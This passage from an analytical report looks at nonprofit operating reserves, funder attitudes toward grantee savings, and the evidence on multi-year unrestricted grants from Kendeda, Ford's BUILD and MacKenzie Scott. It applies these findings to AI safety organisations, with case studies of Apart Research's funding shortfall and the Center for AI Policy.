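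Calabrese (2018), in *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?*, ran a better test with tax data from 1995 to 2011, which include the recession. He found that when a nonprofit's spending fell below its usual trend, reserves reduced the shortfall only slightly. He concluded that the common advice to hold up to six months of reserves is inadequate for keeping all spending on trend through a downturn. It may be enough to soften the cuts while managers look for other money.

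How long a reserve lasts depends on how much income the group loses. A group with six months of reserves that loses 30% of its income can cover the gap for 20 months. If it has only one funder and that funder leaves, the same reserve lasts six months, or three if the group sets aside enough to close properly. Many nonprofits lose only part of their income in a recession, so an AI safety group with one main funder probably needs larger reserves than these studies suggest.

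The evidence from 2020 is weaker. *Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19* (Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah, 2024) combined surveys of nonprofits in Iowa and Nebraska with their financial records from the year before. The October 2020 survey asked about reserves, but only 63 responses could be matched to the records. Nonprofits with reserves about one step larger on a five-step scale, such as four to six months instead of one to three, were 13 percentage points less likely to report budget strain. They were also about 12 points less likely to have received government relief, probably because they needed it less.

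The study found no clear link between reserves and disruption to services. It concludes that reserves make service cuts less likely, but its estimates don't support this. With so few groups, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Lockdowns also closed many programs that had plenty of money, whereas a group with enough cash can keep paying its researchers when a grant is late. The NIH laboratories with a second grant, which got through funding gaps without losing staff, are probably a better guide to what reserves would do for an AI safety group.

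### Why funders may mark down a group with savings

Suppose a funder must choose between two equally good groups, one with two months of reserves and the other with ten. Without a grant, the first may have to close, while the second can apply again next year. A funder who wants to keep as many good groups alive as possible will often choose the first.

Savings can also look like missed work. Our group could use a six-month reserve of $1.2 million to pay five researchers $20,000 a month each for a year. If the reserve stays in the bank for a decade, the work they might have done comes ten years late or never happens. The delay matters more if advanced AI is only a few years away.

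A donor may also worry that their gift will only replace someone else's. Suppose a large funder plans to give a group whatever it still needs to reach its $2.4 million budget. If a small donor gives $100,000 first, the large funder gives $100,000 less, and the group still ends up with $2.4 million. Larks, the forum writer from the discussion of Carey's proposal, thought this displacement was almost total for big AI safety groups that the main funders supported. That was before FTX collapsed, when the field's large donors seemed to have plenty of money.

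A donor worried about displacement needs to know what other funders would do. A group's bank balance is only a rough clue to that, so displacement isn't really an argument against reserves. The worry applies equally to a group with no savings if a large funder is about to fill the gap. A group with ten months of savings may have no large funder behind it, and a small gift would then add to what it has.

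The main argument for reserves is that they work like insurance. A group that keeps $1.2 million in the bank can still spend it later, so the yearly cost is only the value lost by waiting. If a funder thinks a dollar of work this year is worth 10% more than the same work next year, the reserve costs the equivalent of $120,000 a year, before interest. With a 20% chance each year that a renewal fails or comes very late, the reserve is worth keeping if it would prevent more than $600,000 of damage when that happens. That seems likely for a group that spends $2.4 million a year and would otherwise lose most of its staff. Someone who puts a much higher value on work done this year would reach a different answer.

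A large funder could provide the insurance. Ten groups like ours would need $12 million to hold six months of reserves each, but if only two or three were likely to need help in the same year, the funder could cover them with $2.4–3.6 million and let the rest spend their savings on research. This would be more efficient if the groups could rely on the funder to answer quickly, but it wouldn't protect them if the funder ran short of money or changed its strategy.

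Penalizing savings also encourages grantees to spend whatever they receive. Suppose two groups receive the same income for five years, and one saves $600,000 while the other spends everything. If the funder then gives the first group $600,000 less because it has savings, that group has gained nothing by saving. Hull wrote that some grantmakers do roughly this by refusing to fund organizations that have money in the bank. She argued that funders should ask applicants for at least three months of reserves or a plan to build them, and shouldn't treat a surplus as a slush fund.

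The unfairness may not matter to a funder who cares only about results, since the poorer group might still do more with the next dollar. But a funder makes grants year after year, and the habits its decisions encourage will affect the groups it funds later. A reasonable compromise is to count only savings above a sensible target. If our group's target is eight months of spending, or $1.6 million, then savings of $1.2 million wouldn't affect its next grant. If it had $2.4 million, the funder would count $800,000 as available for new work.

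There is some evidence that large savings reduce later giving. Calabrese (2011), in *Do Donors Penalize Nonprofit Organizations with Accumulated Wealth?*, found that contributions fell when a nonprofit's wealth reached a level donors would consider excessive, and he advised managers to build modest reserves. He asked about individual donors, who may know less about a group's finances than a foundation does. Grizzle and colleagues' finding that groups with more donations held smaller reserves is consistent with Calabrese's, but it could also mean that groups with loyal donors feel less need to save.

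In the 2018 study, Calabrese found no significant evidence that reserves led to higher pay for managers, one of the risks that Fisman and Hubbard described. Spending on pet projects, the other risk, would be much harder to see in tax filings.

Funders disagree about how large a reserve is too large. The Hartford Foundation would see a group with no savings as weak, as would Coefficient Giving if the group asked for general support, while other funders might think a group with a year of savings has too much. In his foreword to the workgroup's toolkit, the accountant Richard Larkin advised any organization with more than 12 months' budget in the bank to be ready to explain why it still needs money. He noted that US tax law sets no fixed limit on reserves, as long as the organization uses its assets for its charitable purpose.

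### The Kendeda Fund's reserve grants

The Kendeda Fund, a US foundation that planned to close at the end of 2023, paid its grantees to save so that they could manage without its support. In 2020 it invited 37 of them to apply for matching grants, focusing on groups that spent less than $5 million a year and had less than six months of reserves. Only 17 of the 37 had any reserve fund.

A group that raised one and a half months of expenses would get the same amount from Kendeda, for a total of three months. Its board had to commit to building the reserve and adopt a policy for managing it. Kendeda also offered up to $30,000 for fundraising help before the match began. Any group that qualified and raised its share was sure of the money, because the groups weren't competing with each other.

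Kendeda expected about 20 groups to take part, but 34 qualified. Of these, 29 earned the full match, three earned more than 80% of it, and two got none. Kendeda paid $6.6 million in matching money and over $1 million for fundraising help, and 32 groups ended up with $13.2 million for their reserves. Our group would have had to raise $300,000 to get another $300,000. By saving $120,000 a year, it could have reached three months of reserves in two and a half years instead of five.

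The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Often Live on the Fiscal Brink* (2023) describes how two grantees used the money. The Montana Conservation Corps was seven weeks from bankruptcy in April 2020. Three years later it had $600,000 in reserves and had stopped drawing on its bank credit, which saved it thousands of dollars in interest. The Trace, which reports on gun violence, raised $420,000 for its match. It later lent a staff writer to a podcast that it hadn't budgeted for, knowing that its reserves could pay for freelancers until it raised more money.

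Reserves may also have helped some groups hire. One new executive director told Kendeda that she took the job partly because the board had set aside up to six months of staff salaries.

These results are encouraging but don't show how well the groups would have done without the grants. Kendeda chose grantees it knew well and considered financially stable. Many also had unexpected surpluses because the pandemic had stopped travel and meetings, which made it easier to raise their share. Some donors may have given to the reserve instead of making their usual gift. The amounts were also sometimes small, as with the Montana group's $600,000, which would cover less than three weeks of its $11 million budget.

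A reserve match would still suit an AI safety funder that is leaving an area or worries that its grantees depend on it too much. Coefficient Giving's exit grants pay for about another year of work. A match would cost less and give the grantee a reason to find other donors before the support ends, but a grantee with no other donors would need the exit grant more.

### Reserve targets and donor guides in AI safety

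The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, aims to hold 12 months of reserves, while MIRI aims for two years. For 2026, the Center wanted to raise $400,000 to expand and stay at its target, and it planned to hire three to five people.

A 12-month target makes growth expensive, because the group has to raise each new researcher's first-year cost twice, once to spend and once to hold in reserve. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, $400,000 would pay for only one new hire, with $100,000 left over. The center may have had other income, but a group with this target can't hire as quickly as one with a three-month target.

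Twelve months may be less cautious than it sounds beside the usual benchmark, because the two figures may measure different things. AI safety groups often use "reserves" for all the money they hold, including what they expect to spend this year. MIRI does, and the Center on Long-Term Risk may too. Under that definition, a group that reaches its 12-month target in January and raises nothing else will have no money left in December. The workgroup's three-month reserve, by contrast, should still be there at the lowest point of the year.

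Twelve months of runway is a fairly modest target for a group that depends on slow funders. Our group would need 13 months to try two funders, one after the other.

Donors have used such figures to compare groups. Larks reviewed AI safety organizations every year for six years, comparing each group's budget with its research, and with its reserves to judge how urgently it needed money. In 2021, the Center for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in cash, which it expected to last two to three years, and it wasn't actively seeking donations. That year, Larks thought many of the groups doing the best research were unattractive places to donate, in several cases because they already had enough money for their plans.

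This made sense for a donor who wanted to know where money would help soonest. But a group could have looked less urgent because it had just received its yearly grant or much of its cash was restricted to one project. A group that planned to double its staff would also run out of money sooner than an estimate based on its current budget would show. Larks noted that the Center for the Governance of AI's money wouldn't last as long if it grew faster.

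Larks then stopped writing the reviews, partly for lack of time and partly because small donors' choices seemed to matter less now that large donors had become so important. One reader replied that the reviews might now do more good by influencing the large funders. If so, a misleading reserve figure could also do more harm, since a large funder's decision can cost a group most of its budget.

*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a forum post, argues that AI safety research nonprofits aren't strongly limited by money and that donors should support political advocacy instead, even if they lose a tax deduction. The funding claim may be true of the field as a whole, but it is little help in judging any one research group. Before passing over a group because it has enough money for a year, a donor should ask how much of that money is unrestricted, when the next grant is due and what the group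 has already promised to spend.

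## The trust-based philanthropy debate and the evidence on long, flexible grants

A group needs smaller reserves if its funder has promised it several years of unrestricted money. Supporters of trust-based philanthropy want funders to give this way by default, with light applications and reporting. There is good evidence that grantees like such grants, but much less evidence that the grants achieve more than ordinary ones.

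### Where the approach came from

The term "trust-based philanthropy" comes from the Whitman Institute, a small American foundation that contrasted its long, unrestricted grants with "suspicion-based" philanthropy. Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) published the institute's principles. Pia Infante, then one of the institute's leaders, and other foundation leaders formed the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project shortly before the pandemic, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy* (2024). The Project promotes six practices, which closely follow the institute's principles.

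| Practice | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| Give multi-year, unrestricted funding | Commits for several years and lets the grantee decide how to spend the money |
| Do the homework | Researches a group before asking for any of its time |
| Simplify and streamline paperwork | Accepts proposals and reports that the grantee wrote for other funders |
| Be transparent and responsive | Answers promptly and avoids surprises |
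| Solicit and act on feedback | Asks grantees what it should do better, then does it |
| Offer support beyond the check | Makes introductions and gives advice, if the grantee wants them |

None of the six mentions reserves, though a grantee with unrestricted money can usually save some of it.

The institute put money first because it thought this was the clearest way for a funder to show trust. A funder that answers emails promptly but still decides how the grantee spends each dollar keeps most of its control. John Esterle of the institute also argued that long grants make grantees more candid, because people talk openly about problems when they don't fear losing their next grant. If he is right, a funder that makes one-year grants to monitor its grantees may learn less than it expects, because each grantee has a reason to play down bad news until its grant is renewed.

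Nonprofit Quarterly described two drawbacks of multi-year grants. A funder that has committed its money for years has less left for new groups and issues. It may also make a few grantees the leaders of their field when that isn't good for the field. The Whitman Institute dealt with the first problem by making some targeted grants as opportunities came up.

Early in the pandemic, 806 foundations signed a pledge to adopt parts of the approach, but fewer seem to have changed their grants much. In a poll of the Project's own members, more than two-thirds had introduced or increased general operating support, but only about a third gave most of their money in grants that were both multi-year and unrestricted.

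The Walter and Elise Haas Fund in San Francisco went further than most funders in 2023, when it promised seven nonprofits $500,000 a year each for seven years, or $24.5 million in all. It let them decide how to use the money to narrow racial and gender wealth gaps. For nearly 80 years before that, the fund had mostly made grants of less than $50,000 for up to two years.

### Why foundations make so few of these grants

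*New Attitudes, Old Practices*, a Center for Effective Philanthropy report (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020), found that in the ten years before the pandemic, 57% of grants lasted at least two years and 21% were general operating support, but only 12.4% were both. If funders had chosen length and flexibility independently, the figure would have been about 12% (0.57 × 0.21), so foundations apparently treated them as separate decisions. The data cover foundations that used the Center's grantee surveys, and these may not be typical.

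To find out why the share was so low, the Center surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers (the staff who handle grants) and 212 nonprofit leaders in the winter of 2019–20. Response rates for the three groups ranged from 28% to 35%. It also analyzed interviews with 24 foundations that made an unusually large number of these grants or had greatly increased how many they made.

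Two-thirds of the nonprofit leaders who described the benefits of multi-year general support mentioned being able to plan ahead, and 26% mentioned being able to invest in staff. One explained that with only 12 months of guaranteed money, the organization sometimes offered temporary jobs. But only 41% had received any multi-year general support in the previous year, and for most of them it made up less than a quarter of their foundation funding, so they still had to plan mainly around shorter or restricted grants.

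The chief executives mostly approved of multi-year general support, and 63% wanted more of their grantees to have it. Yet 42% of the foundations surveyed gave none, and roughly 6% gave it to more than half of their grantees. Only 17% of those already giving it expected to give more in the next year.

Most of the foundations that gave no multi-year general support hadn't considered it, because they felt it didn't fit their way of working. One chief executive said the foundation's founder hadn't envisioned such grants. Ten leaders of community foundations said they had too little discretionary money, and six chief executives mentioned their boards. Among the 109 foundations that gave this support or were about to start, only 21 had met any obstacle. Six of these worried about being less able to respond to new needs, two about accountability and two about having to fund fewer groups. Among nonprofit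 leaders, 29% thought foundations didn't give such grants because they didn't trust nonprofits or wanted to stay in control.

Buteau and colleagues concluded that there was no common barrier and that most foundations hadn't made these grants a priority. That conclusion may be too hasty, because a chief executive can favor longer grants in a survey without giving anything up, but a foundation with a fixed budget that starts paying for three years in advance can support only a third as many groups in the first year. Surprisingly, only two chief executives mentioned this tradeoff, and some of the others may never have worked it out.

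Money came up more often in a later survey. In 2024 the Center asked 243 foundation leaders about large (at least six-figure), multi-year, unrestricted grants. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% thought their own foundation should make more of them. When asked why it didn't, 24% of this group said it lacked the money, and another 24% feared that committing future budgets would put it at financial risk. A further 29% said their foundation was already exploring such grants or wanted to expand them. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a trend.

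### Ford's five-year grants

The Ford Foundation launched Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD) in 2016, after an internal review that, according to Devex, found it mostly gave two-year project grants, even to long-term partners. BUILD gives social justice groups five years of flexible funding, part of it for strengthening the organization itself. The foundation has set aside $2 billion for the program over 12 years and made grants to more than 560 organizations.

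Ford hired the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate the program twice. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) draws on evidence from 229 grantees. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on four focus groups, interviews with 27 groups, and a survey of the 289 groups whose first grants dated from 2016 to 2019. The survey got 110 usable replies. The median budget of the 289 groups was about $2.3 million, close to our example group's $2.4 million, and BUILD typically supplied 18% of a group's budget.

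| What grantees reported | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD helped them achieve their mission "to a large extent" | 70% | 83% |
| They were more financially resilient than before BUILD | 76% or 83% | 85% |
| BUILD helped them win new funding | 70% | 76% |
| BUILD helped persuade other funders to give longer or more flexible grants | 53% | 54% |
| Uncertainty about future BUILD money disrupted their planning | 25% | 38% |
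| They couldn't sustain growth that BUILD had paid for | 16% | 30% |
| BUILD had no negative effect on their finances | 50% | 15% |

The second row has two figures for 2021 because the reports differ. The later one gives 76% for all grantees, while the earlier one gives 83% for all grantees and 76% for those in the Global South. If the earlier report is right, financial resilience hardly changed between the two surveys.

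The last three rows matter most for planning. As the first grants neared their end, more grantees had trouble looking ahead. Ford's BUILD team aimed to discuss the future with each grantee at least a year before its grant ran out. In early 2024, a quarter of the groups surveyed, and 56% of those whose grants ran from 2019 to 2024, still didn't know whether they would get more money. Bisiaux and colleagues had already found that some groups cut back on strengthening their organizations from the third year because they expected the grant to end, while others assumed Ford would renew it.

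ROC United, which organizes restaurant workers, got about 20% of its budget from BUILD and couldn't tell in time whether to hire more people, according to its former president. Fern, an environmental group that got 10–15% of its budget from BUILD, learned early that it wouldn't get a second grant, and its finance manager said that knowing this had helped. Early notice, even of bad news, was probably more useful for planning than the uncertainty ROC United faced.

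A long grant postpones the problem of renewal but doesn't remove it. With five years of funding, three months of it set aside for wind-down costs, our group could plan 57 months ahead on the first day. At the start of the fifth year, if it had heard nothing about renewal, it could plan only nine months ahead, the same as a group with a new one-year grant.

The evidence on reserves is thin. The evaluators found usable accounts for only 22 groups, 17 of which had increased their unrestricted savings. The median increase they observed was 0.9 months of reserves, or $180,000 for our group. The main text says that the median group gained 3.7 months over a five-year grant, but this is a projection from a median gain of 0.73 months a year. The observed increase and the annual rate are hard to reconcile, because all 22 sets of accounts covered at least two years of change, and a group gaining 0.73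 months a year would gain almost 1.5 months in two years.

BUILD grants can't account for all of these savings. Among the groups whose savings grew, the average increase was 2.1 times the size of the BUILD grant, so more than half of the increase must have come from elsewhere even if they had saved every dollar Ford gave them. Some of the other money may still have come because of BUILD, since most grantees said it helped them raise funds.

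The evaluation also compared groups by what happened after their first grant. Of those that received a second BUILD grant, 91% said the program had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 84% of those that moved to other Ford funding and 77% of those still waiting to hear. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues point out that Ford may have renewed the groups that were already doing best. Only five respondents knew they would get nothing more from Ford, too few to analyze, so the survey provides very little evidence on how groups fare after Ford's funding ends. Ford does report in its own summary that some groups without a second grant lost part of the resilience they had built.

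### MacKenzie Scott's one-time gifts

MacKenzie Scott gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in five years. Her gifts have no restrictions on use and no spending deadline, so each recipient decides how many years to make the money last. Most gifts came as a surprise, after Scott's team had researched the organization without telling it. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. For our group, that share would be about $1.85 million, enough for nine months.

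The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied MacKenzie Scott's gifts for three years. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 nonprofits answered its survey, and nearly 90% of them said they had never received a larger unrestricted donation (Fortune, 2022). The second survey went to 1,545 nonprofits and again found few problems (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds*, 2023). For the final report, the Center received responses from 813 of 1,894 recipients and examined tax filings from recipients and from similar nonprofits that Scott had not funded.

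Most recipients spent the money slowly. By the summer of 2024, those that received gifts in 2020 had typically spent 60%, and those that received them in 2021 had spent 40%. More than half of all recipients had put some of the gift into reserves or planned to. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's unrestricted savings covered about twice as many months of expenses as those of the median comparison organization. Almost any organization's reserves would rise right after a gift this large, so the more useful finding is that recipients still had a good deal of the money two years later.

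Recipients also increased their spending by nearly 50% over the same period, compared with about 25% for the comparison group. About two-thirds used the gift to hire, typically adding two people, and only 2% of those had failed to keep the permanent jobs they created. Nearly 40% of leaders planned to stay in their posts longer because of the gift. That could matter a lot to a research group with a five-year project, since losing its director might do as much harm as losing a grant.

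When the Center asked foundation leaders about the main drawbacks of Scott's approach, 62% chose the risk of a funding cliff, a sudden drop in income when the money runs out that leaves an organization with costs it can't cover. Only 7% of recipients, however, expected a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs, and another 21% expected some. Recipients from 2020 were no more worried than later recipients.

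These answers are reassuring, but only 15% of the recipients had spent the whole gift, so most hadn't yet had to manage without it. Having no deadline probably does reduce the danger of a sudden shortfall, because a group can slow its spending if other money fails to arrive. Under a grant with a fixed end date, it may have to spend the money by then or return it.

Foundation leaders also feared that other funders would stop giving to Scott's recipients. This seems to have happened only occasionally. Half of the recipients found fundraising easier after the gift, and 13% found it harder. Seven percent said a funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott. Sixteen percent of the foundation leaders said a gift from Scott would make them less likely to support an organization.

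The comparison with similar nonprofits makes this study stronger than the BUILD evaluations, which had no control group. But the Center matched the nonprofits by budget, field and sources of income, while Scott's team had looked for stable finances, good leadership and a strong record, so recipients might have grown faster even without the gifts. The tax data also cover 1,087 recipients in the year before the gift but only 512 two years after it, so the later figures describe mainly the early recipients. The Center received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

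Neither Ford nor Scott chose grantees at random, and most of the evidence is grantees' opinions of money they had received. Some BUILD grantees were still hoping for more money when they answered. So these studies can't show how much of a group's success came from the grant, or whether an average nonprofit would do as well with one. They also can't separate the effect of a longer commitment from the effects of more money and fewer restrictions, since grantees often got all three at once.

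The lack of widespread trouble is more convincing. If large flexible gifts often seriously harmed carefully chosen organizations, the 813 replies should have shown some sign of it, even if some groups that did badly didn't answer. Bridgespan, the consultancy behind the overhead studies, reached a similar conclusion about large unrestricted grants from the Ballmer Group, another American funder.

A funder could learn more by assigning long grants by lottery. It could approve 20 groups for the same amount per year, pick ten at random to receive three years of money at once, and give the rest one-year grants with the usual chance of renewal. After two years, it could compare staff departures and finished projects between the two sets of groups. The lottery would be fair if the funder couldn't afford long grants for everyone.

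### Critics and their answers

Dan Goldenberg runs the Call of Duty Endowment, which funds nonprofits that help veterans find jobs. Inside Philanthropy's *Five Questions We Should Be Asking About Trust-Based Philanthropy* recounts that he tried trust-based giving and called the results "decidedly lackluster". Placing 1,000 veterans in jobs took almost four years. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project replied that funders should base their goals and strategies on the views of people who work on a problem or live with it.

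That reply doesn't really answer Goldenberg. A nonprofit can agree that veterans need jobs and still be bad at finding jobs for them. But his case is one funder's experience, and the poor results may have come from choosing the wrong grantees rather than trusting them too much.

Inside Philanthropy suggests that the right approach depends on the goal. A funder that wants to place a certain number of people in jobs can count them and pay for what works. A funder building a new field often can't measure progress as easily, and general support may be the only way to get small organizations started. AI safety includes both training programs, which can count the graduates who find jobs in the field, and research groups, which can't count the disasters they prevented. Under the OECD's contract theory, however, restrictions are the better choice when results are hard to measure. A funder can satisfy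 both arguments by giving general support to a group that does only one kind of work.

Critics also ask whom funders should trust. Supporters usually say the people closest to a problem, but it isn't always clear who they are. Inside Philanthropy thinks most funders fall back on people they already know. The 2020 survey offers some support for this. Program officers most often mentioned the foundation's relationship with the group when explaining how they chose grantees for multi-year general support. Only 20% of the officers had received any training in deciding who should get a multi-year grant.

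In *The Trust-Based Philanthropy Conundrum*, Bradach, Fleming and colleagues (2024) borrow three sources of trust from the sociologist Lynne Zucker: experience of working together, a third party's word, and social similarity. They warn that funders who rely on similarity will favor people like themselves. This is probably a particular risk in AI safety, a small field where many funders and grantees already know each other. Having worked together is a much better reason to make a long grant, yet Bradach and colleagues describe funders that still make one-year project grants to groups they have supported for years. Ryan Carey made the same complaint about AI safety funding.

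Some of the disagreement is political. Many supporters, including Infante, see trust-based philanthropy as a way to shift power and money toward people philanthropy has neglected, especially people of color. The conservative writers James Piereson and Naomi Schaefer Riley object that donors have come to see checking up on grantees as outdated or even racist. But conservative foundations gave think tanks generous, flexible support for decades. A funder can therefore adopt the grant terms without accepting the politics, although some supporters would say that this misses the purpose of the approach.

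Bradach and colleagues, who work for Bridgespan, have a milder objection. They like the approach (Bridgespan has advised Scott on her giving) but oppose searching for a single answer that suits every funder. They compare trust to a dimmer switch, which a funder should turn up or down according to its history with the grantee and what each side knows. They think a one-year project grant can be right for testing a new idea or matching other donations in a crisis. This fits the earlier finding that a funder learns most from a short grant when the group is new and results come quickly.

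They also argue that close control works best when the task is predictable. Setting targets makes more sense for a soup kitchen than for a campaign to change economic policy, where the grantee has to keep adjusting to what others do. Most AI safety research and policy work is more like the campaign. A funder that fixes the tasks of a two-year project in advance may be paying for tests of models that are no longer used by the second year.

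Others complain that giving without conditions is lazy, because a funder with a real strategy would know what work it wanted to pay for. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Stacey Faella and Ryan Roberson argue that trust and strategy are compatible, drawing on the experience of the Woodcock Foundation and one of its grantees, the Southern Coalition for Social Justice. When the pandemic began, the coalition had funding for in-person training on how states redraw voting districts. Its funders let it move the program online, where it reached people who couldn't have traveled. Another nonprofit had a grant to produce written instructions for people leaving prison. It found that they lacked reliable internet access and preferred calls and texts, but felt bound to deliver the written version anyway.

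These examples come from a funder and its grantee, who both had reason to choose flattering ones. Still, the second case shows how a restriction can defeat the funder's purpose. The nonprofit might have solved the problem less formally by asking the funder to change the grant. But Faella and Roberson say the coalition has sometimes had to spend time persuading funders to agree to such changes, and a group that doesn't know its funder well may not dare to ask.

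Trust-based funders can be strategic by doing more checking before they give money. Scott's team studied organizations' finances and records before offering gifts, and the Hartford Foundation's application for general support took longer than the one for project grants. This approach helps established groups but can disadvantage new ones, which have little for a funder to check. A funder that adopts it may therefore still need small, quick project grants to start supporting new groups.

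### Written criteria and regular feedback in AI safety

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the now-closed advocacy group Center for AI Policy, has called on AI safety funders to put their grant criteria in writing. Written criteria would help groups plan even if grants got no longer, because a group likely to fall short could start looking for other funding early.

Some funders already do part of this. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals explained what it expected of groups that wanted general support. But several large funders look for their own grantees and don't accept unsolicited applications. This spares nonprofits paperwork, as the second of the six trust-based practices recommends, but a group that hears nothing can't tell whether the funder rejected it or never noticed it. Scott's private research raised the same concern, and 46% of the foundation leaders in the Center's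 survey named the lack of transparency in her selection process as a drawback. She later added an open call for applications.

Written criteria also have drawbacks. Applicants may shape their plans to match the wording, and a good but unusual idea may not fit any of the criteria. AI safety changes so fast that a funder might also have to revise its criteria every year, which would make them a poor guide for a group planning three years ahead. A funder could limit these problems by publishing broad standards and telling each grantee what it would most like to see before the next renewal.

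Some in the field also argue that regular feedback is better than several years of money without feedback. The table below tests this argument on our group, which needs three months of money to close. It assumes that the funder always renews, and shows how the planning horizon changes with the grant's length and the timing of the renewal decision.

| Grant length | When the funder decides on renewal | Longest planning horizon | Shortest planning horizon |
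|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Six months before the end | 15 months | 3 months |
| Three years | Three months before the end | 36 months | none |
| Three years | A year before the end | 45 months | 9 months |

For most of its grant, a group with three years of funding can plan much further ahead than a group on one-year grants. But if the funder doesn't say whether it will renew until three months before the end, the group reaches a point where it must start closing, while a group on one-year grants with early renewal decisions never does. Early notice helps most when the group is weakest, and a funder can give it without increasing the total amount it pays.

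Feedback from a funder can't replace a long grant. A program officer's praise doesn't guarantee a researcher's salary in the second year, because the officer may leave or the funder may change its strategy. BUILD grantees had five years of money, but many still had trouble planning because they didn't know what would happen after the grant ended. They needed to learn that early, as well as to have the money.

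Coefficient Giving could offer something close to this without much extra work, because its staff already commonly check in with grantees every six months. At the first check-in of a two-year grant, they could tell the grantee what would make renewal likely. A year before the grant ends, they could say whether to expect renewal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would find this harder, because it generally doesn't track its grantees and often changes evaluators.

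## What short runway does to hiring and long projects in AI safety

A group that doesn't know whether its funder will renew its grant still has to decide whom to hire and which projects to start. Several AI safety groups have described making these decisions in 2025 and 2026 with little money in hand. Their accounts are useful, but most come from people who were asking for donations.

### How a short runway costs a group work

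The group with 12 months of money has a five-month wait for a funding decision and a nine-month planning horizon. It might advertise for a researcher on the first day and pick someone who needs four months to get through interviews and leave an old job. The researcher would then arrive at the end of month four, when the director has to apply for more money. Without it, the group would have to start closing five months later.

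The director could wait for the funder's answer before recruiting. If the answer comes at the end of month nine, the researcher starts at the end of month 13, nine months later than if the group had recruited at once. A fixed-term contract would avoid the delay, but the group could promise only five months of work, or eight if it spent its wind-down money on salaries. A candidate with a permanent offer from an AI company may well turn down such a short contract. The director could also offer an ordinary permanent job and hope for a renewal, but the new employee may not know that the job depends on it.

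The same dates affect which projects the group starts. If its staff can finish a test in three months, the group will have results to show the funder when it next applies. An 18-month study will have produced very little by then, and the money could run out before the study ends. The director also loses time to fundraising. Until two large gifts arrived, even MIRI, which had more than a year of money, expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising.

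### Apart Research loses a renewal

Apart Research finds and trains people for AI safety research. Most start at a weekend hackathon, where teams try out a research idea. Some then spend about four weeks developing the idea in a program called the Studio, and a few go on to a three-to-six-month fellowship aimed at publishing a paper.

In the spring of 2025, Apart Research announced that its money would run out in June. It asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and run its programs for 12 months. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months, and raising the same amount again would have covered only eight and a half months of that budget.

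Apart also described what smaller sums would pay for. The last column of the table compares these periods with the length of its programs.

| Amount raised | What Apart would do | Longest program that fits |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | Keep some tools going, cut staff and end all programs | None |
| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months | The shortest fellowship |
| $477,400 | Continue to the end of 2025 | A six-month fellowship, if it starts at once |
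| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 | Two six-month fellowships in a row |

In a forum post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a small donor asked why Apart had no cash reserve and whether it had grown too fast. Apart replied that it had felt confident the Long-Term Future Fund would renew its grant, since it had done better than expected with the previous one, but the fund turned it down. Apart said the fund manager handling the application rated it second among their grants, but the fund didn't have enough money for a grant of that size. Other funders had been slow to answer. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, but it hadn't withdrawn its support, contrary to one commenter's suspicion.

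Apart published a list of things it should have done differently, several of them in forecasting. It assumed its funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024 and planned its size accordingly, and it expected AI safety funding to grow as AI advanced. It took good results as a sign that a funder would renew, and didn't track which funders were running short themselves. It thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer, though it had increased its budget by no more than 50%.

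Apart also wished it had spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts before they decided instead of afterwards. It wanted to publicize its work more widely in the field and to find donors outside AI safety. It estimated that winning over such donors usually takes two years, so a group has to start while its funding still looks secure.

Apart didn't explain in its reply why it had no reserve, but the size of its grants may help explain it. Apart said its general support came in grants of roughly $90,000 to $400,000. Its planned budget was about $80,000 a month, so each grant would cover one to five months. A group in that position has to win several grants a year just to maintain its operations, and has little chance to build a reserve.

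Money for specific research projects was much easier to find. Apart said it received enough of this funding, which it called generous, from sources such as the Foresight Institute, Schmidt Sciences and private companies. Its global search for talent, however, depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Apart could have raised money more easily by concentrating on research topics with open calls for proposals, but it wanted to explore neglected ones.

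After the appeal, Apart Research changed its priorities and reorganized. Its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a successor, but he was also building a for-profit sister company. By November 2025, Apart Research had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. It was at capacity and couldn't support every qualified applicant. It wanted to hire a research project manager for about $90,000 and an engineer for about $100,000 in 2026, but only if donors gave the money first.

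Apart's shorter programs seem to have grown more than its longest one. Between its spring and November announcements, the number of hackathon participants it reported rose from 3,500 to more than 5,000, and the number of people supported in its Studio rose from 40 to 45, while the number of fellows stayed at 105. You would expect this if a group short of money kept its weekend events and cut back on work that takes months. But Apart may not have updated its count of fellows. At least one team was in the fellowship that November, and Apart's count of published papers hadn't changed either, even though a major conference had accepted another one.

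### The Center for AI Policy closes

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, most of whom left after it made its first professional hires that winter. Its director, Green-Lowe, found money easy to raise in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. He estimated that finding and recruiting each new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for the year took about one hour.

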